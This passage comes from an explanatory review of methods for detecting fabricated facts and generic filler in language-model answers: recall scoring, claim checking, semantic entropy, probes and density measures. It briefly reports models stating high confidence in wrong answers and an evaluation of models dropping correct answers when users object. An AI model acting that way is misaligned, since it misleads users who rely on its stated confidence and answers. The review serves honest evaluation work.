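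They are less reliable for a single answer. Even among the original answers, 54% lacked at least one fact on the vital list, so a missing fact is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. For open-ended requests such as biographies, removing the key fact lowered recall only from 40.9% to 29.9%. It is often unclear which facts in a biography are vital, and the lists were about three times as long. GPT-4o also wrote, altered, labelled and checked the answers, so the study wouldn't reveal errors of judgement that the model made at every stage.

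Jafari and colleagues weight the facts an answer should contain, rather than the claims it makes. Their method retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of facts from them. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and adds them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

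Suppose the question is when Varnholt was born, and the list has three facts.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born on 3 May 1951 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She finished her doctorate in 1979 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| She was a hydrologist | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

An answer that gives only her profession and her doctorate covers two of the three facts, so its ordinary recall is 67%, but its weighted recall is 1.00/3.00, or 33%. An answer that gives only the date has an ordinary recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 67%.

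Generic text is less likely to earn credit under this method than under F1@K. The model that extracts the facts is instructed to avoid "general statements that apply to many things", so a platitude should seldom match anything on the list. But coarse answers can lose credit too, because an answer covers a fact only if it states or clearly implies that fact. If the list contains only the full date, 3 May 1951, then "in the 1950s" gets no more credit than the sentence about her curiosity.

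Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three sets of prompts and concluded that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and for one set of general requests, where GPT-4o mini's precision was 33.4% and its recall 7.2%. On the third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall, at 44.4%, and the lowest precision, at 28.6%. It also made the most claims, about eight for each fact on the list, so a model can still gain recall by writing more.

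The absolute figures are also hard to interpret. Mistral-7B's biographies had a precision of 9.9% in this study, but an earlier version scored 54.0% on FActScore in the Core experiments. The model is unlikely to have become so much worse. The retrieved documents yielded only about 11 facts per biography, and the checker marked any claim it couldn't find in them as unsupported. A true fact that the search missed therefore counts as a fabrication in the precision score if a biography includes it, but leaving it out doesn't lower recall, because it isn't on the list of facts used to measure recall.

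When the user supplies the list of facts, the list is complete by design. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of claims and asked for a text based on them. For tasks such as a biography, the model had to include every claim and add none, and the researchers scored the outputs by F1. No model they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this perfectly in more than 30% of its outputs. For summaries, where a good text leaves things out, they scored precision alone, so a summary that repeated one trivial claim from the document would get full marks.

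## How can fabrication be detected?

Benchmarks compare a model's answers with known correct ones. A company whose assistant tells a customer when Edda Varnholt was born has no correct answer on hand, so it needs another way to estimate whether the model made the date up. Researchers have developed four main kinds of detector.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against sources | A search engine or a set of documents | Searches and model calls for every claim |
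| Asking the question again | The same model, with random decoding | Around ten more answers to each question |
| Asking the model how sure it is | An extra line in the prompt | Almost none |
| Reading the model's internal activity | Access to that activity, and labelled examples to learn from | Little per answer, but the labels are expensive |

Most studies score a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Because these studies mostly count wrong answers rather than unsupported ones, flagging a lucky guess lowers a detector's score.

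### Checking claims against sources

A checker first splits an answer into atomic claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Edda Varnholt". It then searches for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much work it takes to verify answers when people make the decisions. They collected two answers from a pool of eleven models to each of 85 questions based on misleading information from Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, and verifying each claim cost about $7.50, or roughly $85 per answer.

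The evidence supported 49% of the claims, contradicted 13% and left 29% undecided. The other 9% were opinions and similar statements that could not be judged true or false. Annotators had about nine web pages for each claim, so claims were rarely undecided because the search found nothing. An invented birth date for an obscure hydrologist would probably be undecided, but so would her real one if the search missed her obituary.

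Niwa and colleagues also gave the claims to six language models to check. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so a checker can have a good overall score and still do badly on the claim the user cares about most.

People also disagree when they label claims. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from biographies and agreed on 73%. GPT-5-nano agreed with each student slightly more often, on about 77%. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the passage behind each original judgement, all the labels matched on 94% of 50 claims. Finding the right evidence may therefore cause more disagreement than interpreting it, although the two studies used different claims.

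The choice of checker can also change the result. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore, a program that compares each claim with ten web search results and credits any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, the measured precision of models that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. Changing the source of evidence or the model that judged it altered the scores more than any of the five training methods tested did.

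A language model can also judge an answer without searching, using its own knowledge or a document the user supplies. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which return only a verdict and its probability. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed.

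| What the judge looked for | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions of known facts, with no source supplied | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invented or unverifiable claims, with no source supplied | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Claims at odds with a supplied source, or not supported by it | 82.7% | 82.7% |

Once a company has the right document, comparing an answer with it is very cheap. For the last task, GPT-6 Sol cost $10.97 to judge 2,675 answers and took about two seconds for each. The best decision model, Perplexity Decider, cost 9 cents and took a third of a second per answer.

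The two judges scored equally on that task but made opposite kinds of error. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim. Perplexity Decider would flag 34 of them, along with 30 sound answers. GPT-6 Sol would flag 47, along with 274 sound answers, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

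These figures may not apply to current models' fabrications. Most of the answers came from older models, and in one dataset GPT-4o was used to insert the errors. On that dataset, all the judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions, but the other dataset used for both tasks showed no consistent gap.

### Asking the question again

If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time, whereas a guess is likely to vary. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method takes ten answers with random decoding and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. The entropy of the groups, in bits, is

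H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. This is the simpler of two versions. The other also uses the probabilities the model gave its answers, and performs about equally well.

Suppose we ask three models for Varnholt's birth year ten times each. Fine-tuning has taught the third to guess 1950 for any scientist it has no information about.

| Model | Ten answers | Calculation | Entropy |
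|---|---|---|---|
| Obituary | 1951 ten times, in different words | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| Conference programme | 1952 three times, 1951 and 1953 twice each, 1949, 1950 and 1955 once each | (0.3 × 1.74) + 2 × (0.2 × 2.32) + 3 × (0.1 × 3.32) | 2.45 bits |
| Fixed guess | 1950 ten times | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |

Semantic entropy correctly separates the first two models. But the third model's answer is also a fabrication and has the same entropy as the obituary model's correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't suited to errors a model makes consistently. Resampling also misses generic text, which can stay much the same from run to run.

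The method can also raise a false alarm when a model varies how specific it is. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the year doesn't imply the day, so the method counted two meanings and treated the answer as doubtful.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording rather than the meaning. The models were from the older Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. For longer text, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies into claims, turned each claim into questions and asked those questions again, which multiplies the computation needed.

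Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, describe a test that takes less computation because it needs only two answers. The model first gives its most probable answer. It then answers again, but the program rejects any word that would repeat the first answer's meaning. When the program blocked a model from naming Paris as the capital of France, the model kept attempting the name, even producing "Par-ee". Asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. A classifier uses how strongly the model resists changing its answer to predict whether the first answer is right.

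The new method typically used 3.6 times as much text as the original answer, compared with ten times for semantic entropy. Its AUROC was 0.75 and 0.78 on two Llama 2 models, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy on both. However, its classifier had learned from 1,300 questions in the same trivia collection, while semantic entropy needs no training, so the new method had an advantage in this comparison.

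### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to check for fabrication is to ask the model for a confidence score. Kim and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a score from 0 to 100% on about 9,300 questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers. When the response was "I don't know" or a refusal, the score was almost always near zero, so it added little to what the wording already showed. A model like the one in the conference-programme example could answer "1952" with a stated confidence of 90%, even though it gives that year a probability of only 12%.

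Another version, called P(True), measures confidence from the model's probabilities instead of its words. The model sees its answer beside other answers it has produced, and labels the answer true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is its confidence. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.70, well below that of semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve with larger models.

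Newer models are still overconfident when they judge text. Liu and colleagues found that every judge's probabilities were too high on average, and that the two GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the other decision models. The decision models' confidence was only moderately useful for telling correct verdicts from mistaken ones.

### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answer doesn't express, as the features for familiar and unfamiliar names showed. A probe is a small classifier trained to find such information. In its simplest form it calculates

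p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one token, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They worked in four steps:

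1. They asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
3. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the model's activity near its final layers.
4. When the model wrote a new answer, the probe scored every token, and each name or date received the highest score of any of its tokens.

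The last step matters because the sign of invention may appear in only one token, such as the final digits in "born in 1946".

The simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. A second version, which also makes small adjustments to the model, reached 0.90, while a form of semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71. At a threshold where the second version wrongly flags 10% of supported items, it catches 72% of hallucinated ones. The simple probe adds almost no computation, because it uses numbers the model has already calculated.

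The labels limit how good such a probe can be. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Counting unsettled items as hallucinated also trains the probe to flag true details that are hard to find online.

The probe flags invented items, so it can miss a false connection between real ones. If a model wrote that Varnholt had studied at a real university she never attended, the text would contain no invented name to flag. Obeso and colleagues also tested having the model stop and output "I don't know" as soon as a token's score was too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for use in products.

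Evidence on how well probes work outside their training data is mixed. A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from others, and the probes did well on medical questions and mathematics problems that they hadn't been trained on. But probes trained only on short trivia answers did much worse on long ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple classifier of this kind did worse on questions that differed from its training questions. A company should therefore test a probe on its own users' questions before using it.

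### Which errors does each method find?

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of detector on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and introduces a new one that removes words from the question. In the paper's example, the model was asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. It chose Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars. According to the researchers, the model links Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and this link outweighed the rest of the question.

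The detector blanks out the word or phrase that most affects the model's choice, then tests the remaining words and phrases. Removing a misleading phrase tends to make the model favour the other candidate if its first answer was wrong, whereas if the first answer was right, the model tends just to become less certain. A classifier is trained to distinguish these two responses. The table gives each method's AUROC on questions about scientists, trivia questions and school mathematics problems.

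| Method | Scientists | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing words from the question | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Internal activity (best of three methods) | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT (resampling) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy (resampling) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Comparing both candidate answers with evidence | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Comparing answers with evidence worked almost perfectly for the scientists, because the checker had their full profiles, but it did no better than chance on the mathematics problems. The new method did best on trivia, but like the probes, it learned from labelled answers, and it also requires a second candidate answer to compare with the first.

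Resampling worked less well on trivia partly because of the kind of errors the model made. Tong and colleagues classified 48% of its trivia errors as "wrong knowledge", where the model confidently and consistently gives an incorrect answer. Only 2% came from unstable reasoning that changes between attempts, the kind of error repeated sampling should help with most.

### Doubt and confident error

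Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, which excludes "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe 1952". They divide hallucinations by whether the model can answer correctly when the question is asked differently.

To test this, they asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints. They also varied the instructions and used five decoding settings. If the model did not answer the original question correctly, they classified the error with one of three labels.

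| Label | Result across all the wordings and settings |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Right at least once |
| Expressed uncertainty | Never right, but openly unsure at least once |
| Confabulation | Never right and never openly unsure |

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. A semantic illusion in a language model is likewise supposed to be an error the model makes despite having the relevant information, while a confabulation suggests that the model lacks the information or can't retrieve it.

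Ten paraphrases gave mostly the same labels as thirty, but a correct answer to one paraphrase may be luck. The conference-programme model gives the correct year, 1951, a probability of about 11%. If it guessed the year independently for each of 30 paraphrases, it would be right at least once 97% of the time, and its error would count as a semantic illusion. For the typical semantic illusion in the experiment, only 13 to 17% of paraphrases got a correct answer, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't make the correct answer more likely, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

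Their audit of 91 papers found that researchers seldom make these distinctions. 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, however the model worded it, 21% as text unfaithful to a source, and 4% as text that contradicts itself. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as different from estimating uncertainty. About 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge to fix their errors, but most of these had never checked whether rephrasing the question would be enough.

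The researchers then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the questions twice, first using instructions that asked only for an answer, then with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives the results for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty, which score answers from 0 to 1.

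| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average detector score, no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Average detector score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

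When the model was invited to admit doubt, nearly nine in ten confabulations changed category, mostly to expressed uncertainty. The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty under both labellings, although it isn't hallucination by this definition. They missed half of the remaining confabulations, in which the model admitted no doubt despite the invitation.

Kim and colleagues count a high score for expressed uncertainty as a failure, but this underrates the detectors. The invitation affected only the labels, and the detectors received only the original question. Most of the questions in the uncertain group had been confabulations under the first labelling, so the model had answered the original question with no sign of doubt. If the conference-programme model answers "1952" to a plain question but "I don't know" when invited, the question goes in the uncertain group. The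 user who asked the plain question still received a confident fabrication, and a detector that flagged it would have been useful.

In these results, the detectors found errors more readily when the model was close to admitting doubt than when it insisted on its answer. A study that pools all wrong answers can therefore make a detector look good by counting errors that one extra line in the prompt would have exposed. As developers train models to admit ignorance more often, a larger share of the remaining errors may be the kind that these detectors miss. The 50% figure is uncertain, though, because it averages seven methods with very different results (a standard deviation of 34 percentage points) and covers only 4% of the errors made by two fairly small models.

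Detectors that used the model's expressed doubt were the best at finding expressed uncertainty but the worst at finding confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that used the model's internal activity found the most confabulations, which supports using probes to find errors that don't show in a model's wording. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they detected, and most other methods corrected almost none.

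The scheme has no category for generic output, because it classifies every reply as correct, openly uncertain or wrong. The sentence about Varnholt's early curiosity doesn't give her birth date and expresses no doubt, so it would count as wrong. If the model gave that sentence under every wording, the scheme would label the question a confabulation, even though the sentence might be true. The answer "in the 1950s" could receive the same label, though adding "probably" would make it count as openly uncertain. Such cases were probably rare in this experiment because the instructions asked for short factual answers.

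## How can generic text be detected and told apart from fabrication?

Fabrication detectors look for unsupported claims. The sentence about Varnholt's early curiosity makes almost no checkable claim, so these detectors may miss it. To find generic text, a tester has to measure how much information relevant to the question an answer contains.

### Does the model prefer a stock reply?

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, proposed a test called Relative Utterance Quantity. For prompts from the model's training data, it compares the probability of the reply that followed in the data with the probability of "I don't know". Both are averaged per token so that length doesn't decide the result. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the real reply gets the higher probability. It should be close to 100%, because the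 model was trained on these replies.

A standard conversational model, trained on about 80,000 turns of everyday dialogue for English learners, scored 28.5%, meaning it preferred "I don't know" for 71.5% of the prompts. Better training settings, such as a different vocabulary size, raised the score to 95.3%. Human ratings improved much less, with average coherence rising from 3.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and average interest from 2.6 to 2.7.

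Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, had tried to remove generic replies from the training data instead. For each reply, they calculated the entropy of the prompts it followed. A reply that followed eight different prompts equally often has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that followed a single prompt has 0. High entropy means that a reply fits many prompts, which is close to the definition of generic output. When Khayrallah and Sedoc applied this filter without changing the training settings, the score rose only to 37.9%.

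The filter misses platitudes that are worded differently each time. About 87% of the utterances in the data had zero entropy because they were paired with only one other utterance. Csaky and colleagues tried grouping utterances by meaning, but one group contained more than 5,000 utterances that clearly didn't mean the same thing.

Relative Utterance Quantity measures a model's habits, not single answers. It also requires the model's probabilities, which an outside tester may not have. A preference for "I don't know" may be right when the training data doesn't cover the question. The conference-programme model, for example, should prefer it to "3 May 1951". To test for modern platitudes, one could replace "I don't know" with the sentence about curiosity.

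### Measuring the wording

Other measures need only the text. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives it in context, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (2021) describes a theory in which the information content of a text is the sum of its words' surprisals. Predictable padding should therefore have low surprisal per word. Shaib and colleagues use a related measure, the average token entropy under the older model GPT-2, but they treat a higher average as a sign of lower, not higher, density.

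Surprisal can't separate fabrication from knowledge, because a language model with no information about Varnholt assigns the same surprisal to "17 September 1946" as to "3 May 1951". It is also becoming less reliable for detecting generic text. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word combinations than human writers did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

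To separate wording from content, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning but replaces unusual phrasing with common phrasing. Almost all the frontier models' original sentences were less predictable than these paraphrases. So some of their surprisal came from the phrasing, and a sentence with little content but unusual wording could be mistaken for a dense one. The trend may not last, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

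Idea density, a simpler measure, is the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions divided by the total number of words. *Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* gives the example "The old man walked slowly down the dusty road", which has five ideas in nine words (the paper counts eight), for a density of 0.56. The next table applies the formula to three of the answers about Varnholt, counting "was born" as one verb.

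| Answer | Ideas | Words | Idea density |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born on 3 May 1951." | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| "She was born on 17 September 1946." | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| "Her early years gave her a lasting curiosity about the natural world." | 5 | 12 | 0.42 |

The generic sentence scores highest because the formula counts adjectives but ignores dates. Different measures of density may also be only weakly related. In *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*, idea density had almost no correlation (0.05) with a measure based on word meanings, though the sample was only about 30 people.

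Repetition is easier to measure, because compression programs shorten files by replacing repeated sequences, so repetitive text shrinks more. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that machine-written texts compressed more than human texts of similar length, and that they became more compressible as they got longer, while human texts did not. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection of machine-written text and 870 times in the human one. The paper links this lack of variety to low information density.

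Models can overuse stock phrases and rare ones at the same time. In one coding session that Clark and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 5 used the odd phrase "verified red against the original" four times.

Sentence patterns can also repeat. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) defines a template as a sequence of four to eight parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb, that recurs across a set of texts. Templates are a sign of formulaic writing, which can still be informative. A list of a hundred scientists' birth dates could use the same sentence pattern throughout and give a new fact each time.

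Unlike these measures, coverage takes the question into account. It compares an answer with a list of facts that a good answer would include, as recall scores in benchmarks do. *The Severance Problem* (2026) divides such a list into facts whose absence makes an answer unsafe and facts whose absence makes it generic. For a patient asking about two medicines, the need to take them four hours apart would belong to the first group, and a convenient time of day for each dose might belong to the second. But someone has to write the list, and a missing fact doesn't show whether the model simply left it out or made something up in its place.

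### What professional editors call slop

Shaib and colleagues tested whether people recognise empty text more reliably than these measures. They used their survey of 19 experts to define seven kinds of fault, grouped under three themes. Five professional copy-editors tried out the scheme. Three of them, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries. The articles included human-written originals and versions by models such as GPT-4o.

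All three editors read the same 45 articles and 10 short answers. They first judged whether each text as a whole was slop, then highlighted faulty passages and labelled each fault. The table gives two measures of their agreement on which faults each text contained. For both, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, but rare labels affect Gwet's AC1 less.

| Theme | Fault | What it covers | Gwet's AC1 | Kappa |
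|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little content | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Text that doesn't address the question | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sidedness, or no viewpoint where the text needs one | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 | 0.13 |
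| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Generic output falls under two of these labels, density and relevance. Under density, the editors' guide lists statements that would fit almost any context. Its example for relevance is a runner who asks how to improve a marathon time and is told that running is good for the heart. Its example of a factuality fault is an invented publication by a Harvard researcher.

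The editors hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. Kappa for the three pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, and AC1 from 0.07 to 0.21. They agreed more about where the problems were, with 64 to 80% of one editor's highlights overlapping another's.

The study by Shaib and colleagues provides only weak evidence that editors can agree on which texts say too little. The density label meets the study's threshold for reliability, an AC1 above 0.5, mostly because one pair of editors had an AC1 of 0.94. Those two rarely used the label, so they mainly agreed that it didn't apply. The third editor highlighted far more text and had an AC1 of only 0.23 and 0.30 with the other two.

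The editors' use of the label "slop" also depended on the kind of text. In news articles, the faults that best predicted the label included low density, irrelevance and poor tone. In short answers, they were factual errors and poor structure. A high slop score could therefore indicate either generic text or fabrication.

Language models were worse at finding slop. The researchers gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini and asked whether each text was slop. The models called 3 to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and found at most 12% of the texts the editors had labelled as slop. When GPT-5 had to pick out the faulty passages, no more than about a fifth of the text it chose matched the editors' highlights. A small Qwen model that the researchers trained for the task did better, with precision and recall of about 30%.

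When GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time, it identified the news articles with faults about as well as random flagging would. It marked something in 80% of the articles, compared with 82% for the editors, and had a precision of 81% and a recall of 83%. If 82% of articles contain a fault, a program that flags 80% of them at random will have a precision of about 82% and a recall of about 80%. GPT-5 also found a density problem in every article, while the editors found one in about a third.

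### Changing the question

The most direct test for generic text is to change the question. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied this kind of test to models' descriptions of themselves. The researchers measured the behaviour of 12 models in nine evaluations, including one of how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected. Then they showed each model the test questions and asked it to predict its own behaviour.

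The models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The models' self-descriptions therefore contained little that was specific to each model, which a reader could not have known from a fluent first-person answer alone.

Entropy makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a tester asks several questions many times each. H(A|Q) is the average spread of the answers to a single question, which resampling measures. H(A) is the spread when the tester pools the answers to all the questions. The difference is the mutual information between questions and answers:

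I(Q;A) = H(A) − H(A|Q)

One way to detect generic text is to measure mutual information, which is how much an answer reveals about which question the tester asked. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) used mutual information to train conversational models in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*. They pointed out that replies can be varied and still uninformative, such as "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you".

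In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to monitor small models during reward training on puzzles and other tasks. Without a correction, the models' written reasoning stayed varied within each task but depended less and less on the task, a failure the researchers call "template collapse". Mutual information fell before the success rate did, while H(A|Q) stayed high. Across training runs, their best estimate of mutual information correlated with success at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

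Wang and colleagues studied reasoning, not fabricated facts, and no study seems to have used both entropies to separate fabrication from generic text. To see how this could work, suppose eight scientists were born one in each year from 1950 to 1957, and a tester asks for each one's birth year equally often. Eight equally likely answers have an entropy of 3 bits.

| What the model does | H(A) | H(A\|Q) | Difference |
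|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each scientist's correct year every time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives each scientist a different wrong year, the same one every time | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Picks one of the eight years at random each time | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Picks one of eight platitudes at random each time | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the same platitude every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 1950 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resampling alone measures only H(A|Q), which is 0 for the correct years, the repeated platitude and both kinds of repeated wrong answer. Adding H(A) separates the correct years from the repeated platitude, but each pattern of entropies still fits two behaviours. Reading the answers is enough to tell a year from a platitude. Telling a correct year from a stable invention requires an outside check, because both are specific, consistent and different for each scientist.

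### How common are stable inventions?

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its most probable reply and in 15 random samples. Larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

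Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54, roughly chance or worse, on the consistent ones. It did poorly on the consistent errors partly because the researchers had selected ones that never varied. Probes that read the model's internal activity also did worse on consistent errors, but stayed well above chance.

A second model can provide an easy outside check. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe on a second model's internal activity improved detection for all four models tested. If two models give different birth dates for Varnholt, at least one is wrong, but only a source such as the obituary can show which.

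### Four steps in order

These results suggest a procedure for classifying an answer. No study seems to have tested the steps together.

1. Swap the question. Ask when several other hydrologists were born, along with someone famous, such as Marie Curie. If the answer stays the same apart from the name, read it. It may be a platitude or a fixed guess, such as 1950 for everyone. If "I don't know" gives way to a date for Curie, it is more likely to be honest abstention than a stock reply.
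2. Resample. If the model's answer changes with the question, ask the original question about ten times. Answers that contradict one another suggest guessing. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that a wide spread shows that the model is uncertain but doesn't reveal the cause.
3. Check sources. An answer that is specific and stable may be knowledge or a stable invention, so look for the claim in a document.
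4. Ask whether a more specific answer was available. Look in the documents the model had, and ask the model for more detail. If the obituary model answers "in the 1950s" and is then asked for the exact date, it should give 3 May 1951 each time. The conference-programme model would give a different date on most attempts, which shows that it was right to stop at the decade.

Swapping comes first because a stable answer means little until the tester knows whether it depends on the question. This order also avoids searching for evidence about a platitude. If the tester has the model's probabilities, Wang and colleagues' method reduces the work in this step. It calculates how likely the model would be to give an existing answer to each of the questions. A specific answer should be most likely for its own question. With 64 questions, a generic answer would match its own question only by chance,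 about 1.6% of the time.

The next table applies the procedure to the five answers about Varnholt. The first answer comes from the obituary model, and the other four come from the conference-programme model.

| Answer | Other names | Same question again | Sources | More specific answer available to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | Date changes | Same date | Obituary supports it | No |
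| Fabricated date | Date changes | Date usually changes | Obituary contradicts it | None that it can support beyond the decade |
| Generic sentence | Much the same sentence | Same or another platitude | Nothing useful to check | Yes, the decade |
| "I don't know" | A date for Curie | Same reply | No claim to check | Yes, the decade |
| "Probably in the 1950s" | Decade changes | Same decade | Conference programme supports it | No |

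### Where the procedure fails

This test can mislabel answers that mix generic text with fabrication. The essay on Varnholt's influence had five generic paragraphs and a citation to an invented book. If the tester swaps in another hydrologist, most of the essay stays the same, so it counts as generic and the citation may go unchecked. It is safer to compare the two essays line by line and send whatever changed to the next steps. The citation would be among the changes, unless the model credited the same invented book to both hydrologists.

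Different questions can have the same correct answer. Someone in France who asks which number to call about a fire, a burglary or a heart attack should be told 112 each time. H(A) is zero here, even though the answer is correct and useful. Swapping is informative only when the correct answers differ, so the tester needs to know something about the subject.

The opposite problem occurs with questions that have many good answers, such as "What did you do today?", an example from Csaky and colleagues. If a model tells a different joke each time it is asked for one about coffee, resampling would make its answers look like random invention, even though the model isn't guessing at a fact.

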